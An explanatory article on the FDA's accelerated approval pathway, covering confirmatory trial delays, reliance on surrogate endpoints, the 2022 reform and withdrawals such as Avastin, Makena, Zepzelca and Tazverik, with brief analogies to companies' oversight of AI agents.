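FDA regulations require the sponsor to study the drug further to "verify and describe its clinical benefit". The sponsor designs, funds and staffs the trial. The FDA reviews the protocol, or written plan, and discusses a completion date with the sponsor. In most cases the trial must be randomized. If the trial confirms the benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. If it does not, the FDA can seek to withdraw the approval, and Congress has given the agency a faster procedure for doing so.

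The FDA approves a drug for a specific use, called an indication, such as small cell lung cancer that has worsened after chemotherapy. One drug can have several indications, each with its own confirmatory trial, so researchers who study the pathway usually count indications. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Before and After Confirmation of Benefit* covers 38 drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2017. The FDA required 52 confirmatory trials for these drugs and typically allowed about four years.

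Cancer drugs account for more than 80% of accelerated approvals. Their sponsors have usually begun with a single-arm trial, in which every patient gets the drug, and measured the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. They have then run a separate randomized trial to measure overall survival (how long patients live) or progression-free survival (how long they live before the cancer grows). A sponsor can also use one randomized trial for both purposes. The FDA grants accelerated approval based on early response rates, and the same patients stay in the trial until the survival results arrive.

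The law does not require longer survival as proof of clinical benefit, and the FDA often accepts less. It has converted many approvals based on progression-free survival and some based on response rate, the same measure that supported the accelerated approval. Gautam Mehta, an FDA reviewer, defended the practice in a 2022 interview with The Cancer Letter, a newsletter on cancer research and policy. He said it mostly concerns rare cancers with a particular biological marker. Tumours seldom shrink on their own, so doctors can credit a high response rate to the drug, and there may be too few patients for a randomized trial. Further data on how many patients respond, and for how long, can then count as confirmation. But surrogates are also used outside these rare cases. For 23 of the 38 drugs in the Medicare study, every confirmatory trial used one as its main measure of effectiveness.

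### Why trials slow down once a drug is on sale

Once patients can get a new drug on prescription, they have little reason to risk being put in a trial's comparison group, as the ddI programme and the COVID-19 vaccines showed. The problem is worst when the confirmatory trial needs the same patients for whom the FDA has just approved the drug.

Suppose a trial needs 600 patients. It enrols 30 a month while it is the only way to get the drug, and 6 a month after approval. If the FDA approves the drug in month 5, the trial has 150 patients and needs another 75 months to enrol the rest. If the FDA waits until month 15, the trial has 450 patients and needs another 25 months. Approving the drug ten months later therefore ends enrolment 40 months sooner.

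Sponsors often avoid the problem by running the confirmatory trial in people at an earlier stage of the disease, for whom the drug is not yet approved. These patients are easier to recruit and may benefit more. But the trial does not test the drug in the sicker patients who are already taking it, so if it fails, doctors still do not know whether the drug helps them.

Sponsors also have less reason to hurry once a drug is approved. Before approval, a company needs good trial results to earn anything from the drug. Afterwards it already has sales, and a bad result could end them. Insurers restrict coverage of some drugs with accelerated approval, which gives sponsors a reason to finish the confirmatory trial, though perhaps a weaker one than they had before approval. Lola Fashoyin-Aje, another FDA official, told The Cancer Letter that sponsors tend to concentrate on the trial that will win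 accelerated approval, with the confirmatory trial "almost an afterthought".

Some sponsors had not enrolled a single patient, or even completed a protocol, more than a year after approval, according to *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is Underway*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had missed their original completion dates. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a review for a non-profit that assesses the value of drugs, cites this finding and describes one of the longest delays.

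In 2016 the FDA approved Sarepta's eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in which the body makes almost none of the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff had thought that dystrophin would have to reach at least 10% of the normal level to make a benefit reasonably likely, but in the trials it stayed below 1%. Sarepta missed the deadline for confirmatory data and still sells the drug. In November 2025 it published confirmatory results for two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, patients on them were not significantly better at climbing stairs than those on placebo. The company still plans to seek regular approval.

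Confirmatory trials finish sooner if they are already running when the FDA grants accelerated approval. The FDA's cancer centre has compared trials that were running at approval with those that were not. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison for 102 cancer indications that later received regular approval.

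| Median time after accelerated approval | Trial running at approval | Trial not yet started |
|---|---|---|
| To regular approval (FDA) | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| To regular approval (Tibau and colleagues) | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| To withdrawal (FDA) | 3.8 years | 7.3 years |

Celecoxib had the longest delay on the FDA's list of withdrawn cancer indications. The FDA approved it in December 1999 to reduce bowel polyps in people with an inherited condition. No confirmatory trial had started, and the indication stayed in place for 12.5 years.

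The table does not prove that an early start causes an early finish. Sponsors that start early may be better organized or more confident in the drug. Tibau and colleagues found that better drugs also finished sooner. Drugs that extended survival took a median of 2.2 years to reach regular approval, compared with 3.7 years for drugs that did not. Drugs that already carried the FDA's most serious safety warning took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 years for drugs without it.

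Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. A survival trial can reach a conclusion only after enough patients have died, and a large effect shows up after fewer deaths. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual error limits and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number is roughly:

deaths needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln HR)²

The hazard ratio (HR) is the death rate on the drug divided by the death rate in the comparison group. A trial needs about 65 deaths to detect a halving of the death rate, and about 630 to detect a cut of one fifth. A long delay in confirming a benefit is therefore weak evidence against the drug, and Tibau and colleagues advise patients and doctors to treat it as a warning.

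Patients outside the trial also have less protection during the wait. An independent board usually watches a trial's interim results and can stop it if the drug seems to be doing harm, but nobody does the same for people who get the drug on prescription.

A company that had already handed work to AI agents would face similar pressures. Its staff might resist going back to the old way of working to run a comparison, and its managers would have little to gain from a test that might force them to take the work back from the agents.

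### What the trials found

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) studied how often cancer drugs given accelerated approval turn out to help patients. They identified 129 indications that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023, of which the 46 approved by the end of 2017 had more than five years of follow-up. They counted a drug as beneficial if a confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. Hayes (2024), in *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty about cancer drugs' benefits*, breaks down the approvals that the FDA converted to regular approval.

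| Outcome by mid-2023 | Indications | Share of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular approval, with longer survival and better quality of life | 7 | 15% |
| Regular approval, with longer survival only | 7 | 15% |
| Regular approval, with better quality of life only | 6 | 13% |
| Regular approval, with neither | 9 | 20% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| No result yet | 7 | 15% |

The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 (63%) to regular approval, but only 20 (43%) had shown a benefit by this standard. Another 19 (41%) had not. Sponsors had withdrawn ten of those, and the FDA had converted the other nine. The remaining seven were still unresolved after a median of 6.3 years.

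The 43% figure counts the seven drugs without a result as failures. Among the 39 drugs with a result, 20 (51%) showed a benefit. If all seven remaining drugs succeeded, the share would rise to 59%, but drugs with slow trials tend to be weaker, so about half is a reasonable summary.

Liu and colleagues also looked at the evidence the FDA used for all 48 conversions among the 129 indications, including the more recent ones.

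| Main evidence for regular approval | Conversions |
|---|---|
| Overall survival | 19 |
| Progression-free survival | 21 |
| Response rate and how long responses lasted | 5 |
| Response rate alone | 2 |
| A confirmatory trial with a negative result | 1 |

They count every row but the first as conversion on a surrogate, which gives 29 of 48, or 60%. (By coincidence, the FDA also converted 29 of the older approvals.) The negative trial did not support conversion on any measure, so 28 would be more exact. Reliance on response rate is recent. Of the conversions Hayes reports, it was the basis for none of the 28 between 2013 and 2020 and for 7 of the 19 between 2021 and 2023.

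Converting a drug to regular approval on a surrogate endpoint can make the uncertainty about its benefit permanent. The FDA can no longer demand a confirmatory trial after regular approval, and the sponsor has little reason to volunteer for one it might fail. Edward Cliff, one of the three researchers, said in the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the agency gives up "significant leverage" when it grants regular approval, because the drug also becomes harder to withdraw. A developer would be in a similar position if it confirmed a prediction about an AI agent by running the same predictor again, since the question would look settled although nobody had checked the agent's conduct.

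Many of the trials also tested the drug in different patients. The indication changed in 30 of the 48 conversions. The new indication was for an earlier stage of treatment in 38% of all conversions, broader without moving earlier in 17%, and narrower in 6%. An expanded indication can benefit patients, but Cliff warned that a trial in a new population can leave the original question open, especially when the result is negative.

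The pattern is similar outside cancer. Liu and colleagues studied 50 non-cancer products that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024, including 12 vaccines and 11 drugs for neurological diseases. Craven (2025) reports in *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints* that 19 had gained regular approval, 28 still had accelerated approval, and sponsors had withdrawn 3. Ten of the 19 conversions relied on surrogate endpoints, and in seven cases the confirmatory trial used the same endpoint as the first trial.

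The 28 unresolved products are not necessarily late. They had held accelerated approval for a median of 3.7 years, and sponsors across the whole group had planned to submit their confirmatory trials after a median of about 4.6 years. The use of surrogates in these trials is a stronger reason for concern. Liu told Craven that nearly all confirmatory trials should have clinical benefit as their main endpoint, because patients can't learn whether a drug helps them if it is both approved and confirmed on a surrogate.

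### The FDA's more favourable count

The FDA's own scientists reached a more favourable conclusion in *A 25-Year Experience of US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval* (2018), that "only a small portion" of indications fail to verify clinical benefit. From the start of the programme in 1992 to May 2017, the agency granted accelerated approval for 93 cancer indications. It considered the benefit verified for 51 (55%), after a median of 3.4 years. Another 37 (40%) had not yet completed their trials or verified a benefit, and 5 (5%) had left the market.

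That conclusion was premature because 40% of the cases were still open. Of the 56 that had reached an outcome, 5 (9%) were withdrawals. Failures also take longer to emerge than successes, so an early count understates the failure rate. Tibau and colleagues checked the status in August 2024 of cancer approvals granted up to 2022. By then 102 had reached regular approval and 30 had been withdrawn, so 23% of the settled cases had failed.

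FDA reviewers consider some such failures acceptable. The 2018 review called the period before a drug's benefit is verified an "accepted tradeoff", according to AJMC, a journal on managed care. Julia Beaver, then chief of medical oncology at the FDA's cancer centre, told The Cancer Letter that withdrawing about 12% of cancer indications was appropriate in exchange for getting transformative drugs to patients years earlier. She added that some people might want a higher withdrawal rate and think the FDA too cautious.

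Her argument is sound but incomplete. If every drug passed its confirmatory trial, the FDA would probably be demanding too much evidence at the start and withholding useful drugs from dying patients. The gains from early access can be large. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gave 911,000 patients an extra 263,000 years of life by 2022, or about three and a half months each on average. Merck says its immunotherapy pembrolizumab reached patients about three years sooner.

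But the trade-off depends on identifying the drugs that fail. It can justify the ten indications in Liu and colleagues' cohort that sponsors withdrew, since patients had a chance of benefit and the drugs then left the market. It is a much weaker justification for the seven with no result, or the nine that gained regular approval without longer survival or better quality of life.

The two sides differ mostly over what counts as success. The FDA counts a drug as verified when it grants regular approval, whatever the endpoint. Other studies, including *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (2025), have counted only drugs that extend life. The shares below are percentages of all approvals in each study, including those without a result.

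| Study | Approvals | Verified or converted by the FDA | Shown to extend life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 46 | 63% | 30% |
| *Costs and benefits of early access* | 90 | 57% | 30% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 | 61% | 20% |

The share of drugs the FDA accepted barely changes between studies, and the share shown to extend survival is about half that or less. Tibau and colleagues also rated the confirmatory trials on a European scale that combines survival, side effects and quality of life. Of the 98 trials the scale could cover, 46 (47%) showed a high benefit, 29 an intermediate benefit and 23 a low benefit. The FDA had accepted all of these drugs, though only a third had proof of longer survival.

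Survival can understate what a drug does. When the cancer of a patient in the comparison group gets worse, doctors often switch that patient to the new drug. In an invented example, the drug adds six months of life whenever a patient takes it, and 70% of the comparison group eventually switch. The average difference between the groups shrinks to:

6 × (1 − 0.7) = 1.8 months

A trial large enough to detect a six-month difference could easily miss this one. Survival also takes a long time to measure in cancers that people live with for many years. Cliff therefore suggests matching the endpoint to the disease, using overall survival for the deadliest cancers and thorough quality-of-life data where later treatments make the survival figures hard to interpret.

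Defenders of surrogates have two harder points to answer. First, overall survival includes deaths that the treatment causes, which tumour measurements leave out. Encainide and flecainide showed how much such deaths can matter. Second, if survival is a poor guide in slower cancers, quality of life ought to fill the gap, but only 35 of Tibau and colleagues' 102 confirmatory trials had reported on it when the FDA granted regular approval, and 14 of those showed an improvement. So when a trial shows no survival gain, often nobody knows whether the patients were better off, and neither side has good support for its claims.

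### The 2022 reform and the meaning of "underway"

In December 2022, Congress responded to the late trials with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it grants accelerated approval, or within a specified time afterwards. It can set the conditions of the trial, including enrolment targets and a completion date. Sponsors must report their progress about every 180 days instead of once a year, and the FDA can use the faster withdrawal procedure against a sponsor that does not pursue the trial diligently.

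The law did not define "underway", which could have meant anything from an approved plan to full enrollment. The FDA set out its interpretation in two draft guidances. The first, from December 2024, covers accelerated approval generally. In it, the FDA says it will specify the conditions for the trial by the date of approval and would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial is not feasible, as RAPS reported.

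The second is FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), published in January of that year. The agency generally intends to treat a trial as underway if it meets three conditions:

- The target completion date is consistent with a prompt and diligent trial.
- The sponsor's progress and plans give enough assurance that the trial will finish on time.
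- Enrolment has begun.

The FDA would judge progress by how many patients have enrolled, how fast others are enrolling and how many hospitals are taking part. Sponsors should propose benchmarks in advance. A preliminary phase to test safety or settle the dose does not count if the confirmatory phase has not enrolled anyone. A single trial that supports both approvals counts if it is on course to finish on time. If approval is likely to make recruitment especially difficult, the FDA may require the sponsor to enrol every patient beforehand.

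The FDA may waive the requirement if the trial depends on a future event, such as an outbreak of an infectious disease. It may also do so for some rare diseases whose course is predictable enough that researchers can confirm a benefit without random assignment, and for very small groups of patients with great unmet need if the sponsor can justify an exception.

Before the drafts appeared, the FDA had applied the idea unevenly. *When is a Confirmatory Trial "Underway" or Conducted with "Due Diligence" Enough* (Tobolowsky, Raver and Valentine, 2025), a law firm's commentary, compares two decisions from early 2024. In February the FDA approved Amtagvi, a cell therapy for melanoma, when the sponsor had randomized 5 of a planned 670 patients and opened 10 of 120 planned sites. In March it refused to approve odronextamab for two types of lymphoma because the sponsor had started only the safety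 stage of the confirmatory trials. Both decisions fit the three conditions on paper. But the Amtagvi trial had randomized less than 1% of its planned patients, so nearly all of the recruiting would have to take place after the drug went on sale.

The rule that a confirmatory trial should come before approval is harder to follow for very rare diseases. Barth syndrome, an inherited disorder that weakens the heart and mainly affects boys, has fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. Its drug Forzinity received accelerated approval in September 2025. The drug's maker, a small company called Stealth BioTherapeutics, had planned to pay for the confirmatory trials by selling a priority review voucher, a transferable right to a faster FDA review that it would receive on approval. It therefore needed the approval before it could fund the trials. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues,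 the company had to begin enrolling patients in early 2026.

The January 2025 guidance still appears to be a draft, and FDA staff listed it as one, "not for implementation", in May 2026. The status of the December 2024 draft is less clear. Neither would bind the agency or the industry even in final form, but the 2022 law already gives the FDA the underlying power, and the agency has said that it generally intends to use it. Tobolowsky and colleagues doubt that a sponsor can always agree with the FDA on the design of a confirmatory trial as early as the agency wants, because the two sides may still be arguing then over whether the surrogate is good enough for accelerated approval at all.

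The drug companies and insurers that Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed mostly welcomed the rule, and the drug companies agreed that it helps recruitment. It is too early to tell how much time the rule saves. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an analysis in which the average time from accelerated to regular approval for cancer drugs fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024. Liu and colleagues found the opposite trend in their cohort, a rise from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers group the drugs. If they group them by approval date, a drug approved in 2022 can appear among the conversions of 2024 only if it took less than three years, so recent drugs seem to convert faster than they do.

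The rule also does not cover drugs that skip accelerated approval. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study by Brian Shkabari and colleagues of 385 cancer approvals between 2006 and 2025. Most were regular approvals based on surrogates, to which this pathway's confirmatory trial requirement does not apply. Response rate was the main endpoint for 10% of approvals in 2006–2010 and 42.6% in 2021–2025, while the share based on overall survival fell from 40% to 18.7%. Stricter terms for accelerated approval could give sponsors a reason to seek regular approval on the same evidence, although the study does not show that this has happened.

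### Ifinatamab deruxtecan

In September 2026, Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew their application for accelerated approval of ifinatamab deruxtecan, even though their confirmatory trial was well advanced. The companies had sought approval to treat extensive-stage small cell lung cancer that had worsened after platinum-based chemotherapy. This disease spreads quickly, and few patients survive for five years.

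The application had looked promising. The FDA had designated the drug a breakthrough therapy in August 2025, and Pharmaceutical Business Review's *MSD, Daiichi Sankyo's ifinatamab deruxtecan receives FDA priority* reported in April 2026 that the agency would speed up its review of the application, with a decision due by 10 October. The main evidence came from a phase 2 trial with 187 patients. Tumours shrank by the required amount in 48.2% of patients, according to BioSpace's *Merck, Daiichi Sankyo retract accelerated approval request for lung cancer ADC* (2026). The first part of the trial randomly assigned patients to one of two doses, but no group received standard chemotherapy for comparison.

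The FDA had also halted the drug's late-stage programme in this cancer in December 2025, because more patients than expected in the phase 3 trial had died of interstitial lung disease, a scarring or inflammation of the lungs. It lifted the halt in January.

On 25 September 2026 the companies announced that they had withdrawn the application after discussions with the FDA. They explained in Daiichi Sankyo's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan Biologics License Application for Certain Patients* that the data did not satisfy the requirements for accelerated approval. They did not specify which requirement, so it is unclear whether the lung deaths, the response rate or the missing comparison group played a role. A late confirmatory trial is an unlikely explanation, because the phase 3 trial had nearly finished enrolling. That trial compares the drug with standard chemotherapy, and the companies will use its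 results for any new application.

The withdrawal delays a possible treatment for people who have little time. But the wait should be shorter than if the trial had barely begun, and doctors will not have to recruit patients who could get the drug outside the trial. This was the partnership's second setback. Kamal Choudhury of Reuters noted that the companies had withdrawn an application for another lung cancer drug, patritumab deruxtecan, in 2025, after it did not extend patients' lives in a late-stage trial.

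## Withdrawing approvals when confirmation fails

Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew their application for ifinatamab deruxtecan before the FDA had approved it, so they had no US sales to lose. Ending an approval is harder because doctors are already prescribing the drug, some patients believe it is keeping them well, and the sponsor depends on the income. Most sponsors still agree to give up the approval when later evidence is unfavorable, but one that refuses can keep its drug on sale for years.

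### From failed trial to final order

The FDA may withdraw an accelerated approval for any of four reasons, which Conti (2024) sets out in *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*:

- The sponsor has not pursued the confirmatory trial diligently.
- The trial has failed to verify the predicted benefit.
- Other evidence shows that the drug is not safe or effective.
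- The sponsor has promoted the drug with false or misleading material.

The FDA may withdraw an approval on any one of the legal grounds, but the law does not require it to. Officials usually first raise their concerns with the sponsor, which may offer more data or ask the FDA to withdraw the approval. Bayer asked for withdrawal in March 2024, after its lymphoma drug Aliqopa failed its confirmatory trial, and waived a hearing, according to AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal*. The FDA then publishes a notice, or removes the failed use from the label if the drug has other approved uses.

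Until the end of 2022, a sponsor that refused to give up its approval could ask for a public hearing, under rules that Witten (2023) describes in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*. The 2022 law replaced the hearing with a written appeal and a meeting, and the FDA explained the details in draft guidance two years later.

| Step | Old procedure | Procedure since the 2022 law |
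|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The FDA's drug centre gives notice and offers a hearing | The FDA gives notice with its reasons and offers an appeal and a meeting |
| Sponsor's reply | Request within 15 days, evidence within 30 | A reasonable deadline set by the FDA |
| Outside advisers | A committee attends the hearing and votes | The sponsor can request a committee only if none has already met on the matter |
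| Public | Comments at the hearing and in writing | Written comments, normally for 30 days |
| Decision | The commissioner, after the hearing | The commissioner, or a senior official with no part in the proposal |

A sponsor that has already argued its case before the advisers now needs a good reason to add new evidence to its appeal. The final order takes effect on the day the FDA issues it. But Conti calls the process "anything but fast" and expects the FDA to use it as a last resort, because sponsors still have many chances to respond.

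Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, was the first to go through the shortened withdrawal process. The FDA approved it in February 2021, and results from its confirmatory trial came a few months later. Patients on Pepaxto went about seven months before their cancer grew, compared with five on an existing drug, but their median survival was about 20 months compared with 25. The difference in survival could have been due to chance. The sponsor, Oncopeptides, agreed to withdraw Pepaxto in October 2021 but changed its mind three months later. The FDA formally proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and issued the final order on 23 February 2024. Most of the delay came before this formal stage, which Congress had shortened and which took less than eight months.

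### Avastin

In February 2008 the FDA gave Avastin (bevacizumab) accelerated approval for a common type of advanced breast cancer, in combination with the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel. The agency's advisers had voted 5 to 4 against it. In E2100, the trial behind the approval, Avastin had delayed the growth of the cancer by more than five months but had not clearly extended life. The drug's sponsor, Genentech, submitted results from two further trials in late 2009.

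| Trial | Chemotherapy given with Avastin | Extra months before the cancer grew | Longer survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.5 | Not shown |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 0.9 | Not shown |
| RIBBON-1 | A taxane or an anthracycline | 1.2 | Not shown |
| RIBBON-1 | Capecitabine | 2.9 | Not shown |

The later trials found a much shorter delay, and Avastin can cause severe high blood pressure, bleeding, heart failure and holes in the stomach or bowel. In July 2010 the advisers voted 12 to 1 to withdraw the breast cancer approval, and in December the FDA proposed to do so. Genentech asked for a hearing. It argued that Avastin might work especially well with paclitaxel and offered to run another trial while the approval stayed in place.

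At the hearing in June 2011, women with breast cancer told the FDA that Avastin was keeping them alive. All six advisers voted against Genentech on every question. The commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the approval for breast cancer on 18 November 2011, eleven months after the agency proposed doing so. Avastin remained on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer if the patient's insurer would cover it.

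### Makena

Makena is a hormone injection for pregnant women who have previously given birth too early. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in February 2011 after a trial with 463 women. Of those on Makena, 36% gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. The trial was too small to measure the outcome that mattered most, the baby's health, so the FDA relied on the time of birth instead and required a second trial.

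The second trial enrolled 1,708 women, and the sponsor announced in March 2019 that it had failed.

| Outcome | Makena | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 35 weeks | 11.0% | 11.5% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication | 5.6% | 5.0% |

Makena stayed on sale for another four years. The FDA did not propose withdrawal until 5 October 2020, and the sponsor asked for a hearing nine days later. The agency took ten months to grant it, and Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA at the time, recused herself because she had dealt with the matter before. Witten, the FDA official who presided, then spent more than a year on preparations, including disputes over documents. The hearing took place from 17 to 19 October 2022. Congress changed the procedure two months later but exempted cases already under way.

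By then the company Covis owned Makena. It agreed that the second trial had not shown a benefit for babies, but argued that the women in it had faced a lower risk than those in the first. Most of them came from outside the United States, partly because American doctors were already prescribing Makena, which made American women hard to recruit. The drug's early release had therefore helped to create the difference that Covis used to explain away the result.

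Covis picked out 87 women at higher risk and claimed that Makena had helped them. It used a new measure, the time from joining the trial to giving birth, capped at 35 weeks of pregnancy. The FDA's drug centre objected that Covis had chosen the analysis after seeing the results and that the measure counted a stillbirth the same as a live birth. Covis proposed to keep selling Makena to a narrower group while it ran another trial, which the centre estimated would take at least ten more years.

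Witten reports that the advisers agreed 15 to 0 that the second trial had not verified a benefit for babies. One thought the evidence showed that Makena prevented early births, 13 disagreed and one abstained. They then voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on sale during a new trial. The patient representative, Ms Ellis, explained that if Makena were on the market, she would get it elsewhere rather than let a trial assign her to the drug or a placebo.

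The FDA issued its final order to withdraw Makena on 6 April 2023, two and a half years after proposing the withdrawal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*). By comparison, the agency had revoked hydroxychloroquine's emergency authorization ten days after the investigators in Britain announced their result. BioPharma Dive reported that the Makena order also covered the generic versions and that the FDA refused the company's request to delay it.

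### Two withdrawals in 2026

Zepzelca (lurbinectedin) received accelerated approval in June 2020 for small cell lung cancer that had grown after platinum-based chemotherapy. The approval was based on how often tumours shrank and for how long. The confirmatory trial, LAGOON, randomly assigned 724 patients to one of three treatments. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) gives the results.

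| Treatment | Patients | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| Zepzelca alone | 240 | 8.7 months |
| Lower dose of Zepzelca plus irinotecan | 242 | 10.9 months |
| Topotecan or irinotecan | 242 | 10.7 months |

Jazz Pharmaceuticals, the sponsor, announced the result on 12 June 2026. In August it said it had agreed with the FDA to request the removal of this use from the label, and the approval ended on 30 September. Severe side effects were less common with Zepzelca alone (35% of patients) than with standard chemotherapy (about 64%). Some patients might accept a shorter life for an easier treatment, but the FDA had granted the approval on the expectation of a benefit that LAGOON did not show. Zepzelca remains approved as a maintenance treatment in combination with another drug.

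Tazverik (tazemetostat) left the market because some patients taking it developed new blood cancers. The FDA had given it accelerated approval in 2020 for epithelioid sarcoma, a rare soft-tissue cancer, and for follicular lymphoma. Doctors began finding the new cancers in trial patients while the confirmatory trial in lymphoma was still running. By 6 March 2026, according to the FDA's safety alert, 18 of the 318 patients on Tazverik (5.7%) had developed them, and three of the 18 had died. There were no cases in the comparison group. At approval, the known rate of these cancers was 1.7%.

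The trial's independent monitoring committee advised all patients on Tazverik to stop at once. Three days later, Ipsen (2026), which owns the drug, announced that it was withdrawing Tazverik for every use. The FDA ended the approval on 22 June, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Pulls Approval of TAZVERIK Cancer Drug* (2026). Some patients developed a blood cancer after they had stopped taking the drug, so stopping it did not end the danger. People with epithelioid sarcoma also lost a treatment because of a trial in a different disease, in which patients took Tazverik with two other drugs.

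| Drug | Bad result known | Approval ended | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin (breast cancer) | Late 2009 | November 2011 | About 2 years |
| Makena | March 2019 | April 2023 | About 4 years |
| Tazverik | March 2026 | June 2026 | 15 weeks |
| Zepzelca | June 2026 | September 2026 | 16 weeks |

The 2022 law may have encouraged the quicker exits, since a sponsor now gains less time by refusing. But neither sponsor contested withdrawal, so the two cases are poor evidence of how the new procedure works in a dispute. Jazz could also keep selling Zepzelca for its other use, whereas withdrawal would have ended all sales of Makena.

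### How many approvals end, and how soon

In May 2026, the FDA's *Withdrawn* page for cancer drugs listed 31 uses of drugs, 25 of them withdrawn since 2020. Li and Wei give the same totals but mistakenly count them as drugs, although three of the uses are for one drug, the immunotherapy Tecentriq. Withdrawn uses of Zepzelca and Tazverik bring the total to at least 34. The FDA's *Withdrawn* page for conditions other than cancer and infectious disease lists seven products, including Makena and aducanumab.

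According to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024), the FDA had withdrawn 41 of 315 accelerated approvals (13%) across all diseases by May 2024. Almost a third of the 315 were still unresolved, so 13% is not a failure rate.

The rise in withdrawals since 2020 came largely from a decision by the FDA's cancer office to re-examine approvals whose confirmatory trials had failed or never finished. Sponsors voluntarily withdrew 20 uses in about two years from December 2020, according to Citeline's *Two Years In US Accelerated Approval Withdrawals*. Many of those drugs had been approved years before, so the rise does not mean that new drugs became worse.

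Withdrawals also seem to come sooner. The AACR reports that Liu and colleagues' study of cancer drugs found that the time from accelerated approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for drugs approved in 2013 to 3.6 years for those approved in 2017. The true improvement is probably smaller, because the study ended in mid-2023 and missed any later withdrawals of drugs approved in 2017. The 2013 figure also rests on very few drugs. The FDA's list contains one withdrawn cancer use approved in 2013, which lasted 9.5 years, and six approved in 2017, which lasted a median of 5.0 years.

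The median time from approval to withdrawal for the 31 entries on the list is 3.8 years. The quickest withdrawal took 1.3 years, and seven took more than eight years. These times include the wait for the confirmatory trial, which is usually the longest part.

### Why withdrawal is slow

The simplest reason for sponsors to contest a withdrawal is money. Suppose a drug earns $25 million a month and a hearing costs the sponsor $5 million. About six days of sales cover that cost, and each further month of delay brings in another $25 million. Under the old procedure, a sponsor could therefore profit from contesting a withdrawal even if it eventually lost.

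Patients may also resist withdrawal. Someone whose cancer has been stable for two years on a drug will naturally credit the drug, but some cancers grow slowly anyway, and hearings leave out the patients who died on the same treatment. The women who spoke up for Avastin may have been right about their own cases, but nobody could tell from their accounts, because nobody knew how they would have fared without it.

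Withdrawal is even harder when there is no alternative. Makena was the only approved treatment for preventing early birth, which disproportionately affects Black women, and Covis argued that withdrawing it would leave these women without options. Dr Ellenberg, one of the FDA's advisers, replied that "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work." A company might similarly hesitate to withdraw an AI agent if its staff could no longer do the agent's work.

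The last difficulty is the burden of proof. The law requires the sponsor to show that a drug works, but some people expect the FDA to show that it doesn't, which is much harder. The adviser who abstained on Makena did so because the trials had not shown it to be ineffective. Ellenberg agreed that no study could prove it ineffective, and concluded that doctors were back where they had been before anyone studied the drug.

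In the second trial, 1,130 women received Makena and 578 received a placebo. Births before 35 weeks were half a percentage point less common on Makena, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.7 points fewer to 2.7 points more. The first trial had found a cut of about a third, which would be 3.8 points from the second trial's placebo rate of 11.5%, just outside that interval. A smaller benefit was still possible, so Covis had some reason to call the trial too small. But an approval needs evidence that the drug works, and the best estimate of its effect was close to zero.

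### When a failed trial misses a real benefit

A drug can fail on average and still help some patients. In an invented example, 40% of patients die within a year, and a drug cuts that to 20% for the one patient in ten who has a particular mutation. It does nothing for the rest. The overall death rate falls only from 40% to 38%. In a trial with 1,000 patients in each group, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A trial that enrolled only patients with the mutation would probably find the benefit with 100 in each group.

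Iressa (gefitinib) received accelerated approval for lung cancer in 2003, but a trial with about 1,700 patients then found no clear gain in survival. Researchers meanwhile found that the drug worked mainly in tumours with certain mutations in a gene called EGFR. In 2005 the FDA limited Iressa to patients who were already benefiting from it, and the approval formally ended in 2012. The agency approved it again in 2015 for patients whose tumours carry the mutations. Blenrep, a myeloma drug withdrawn in 2023, also returned in late 2025 as part of a combination that had beaten standard treatment, according to AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology*.

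But searching a failed trial for a group that did well nearly always turns one up. If a useless drug has a one in 20 chance of seeming to work in any one group, and the sponsor examines 20 independent groups, the chance that at least one looks promising is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Genentech had suggested that a protein in the blood might identify the women who benefited most from Avastin, but it did not do so in a later trial. The FDA's *Makena (hydroxyprogesterone caproate injection) Information* likewise concludes that nobody has shown Makena to be effective in any subgroup, including women at high risk.

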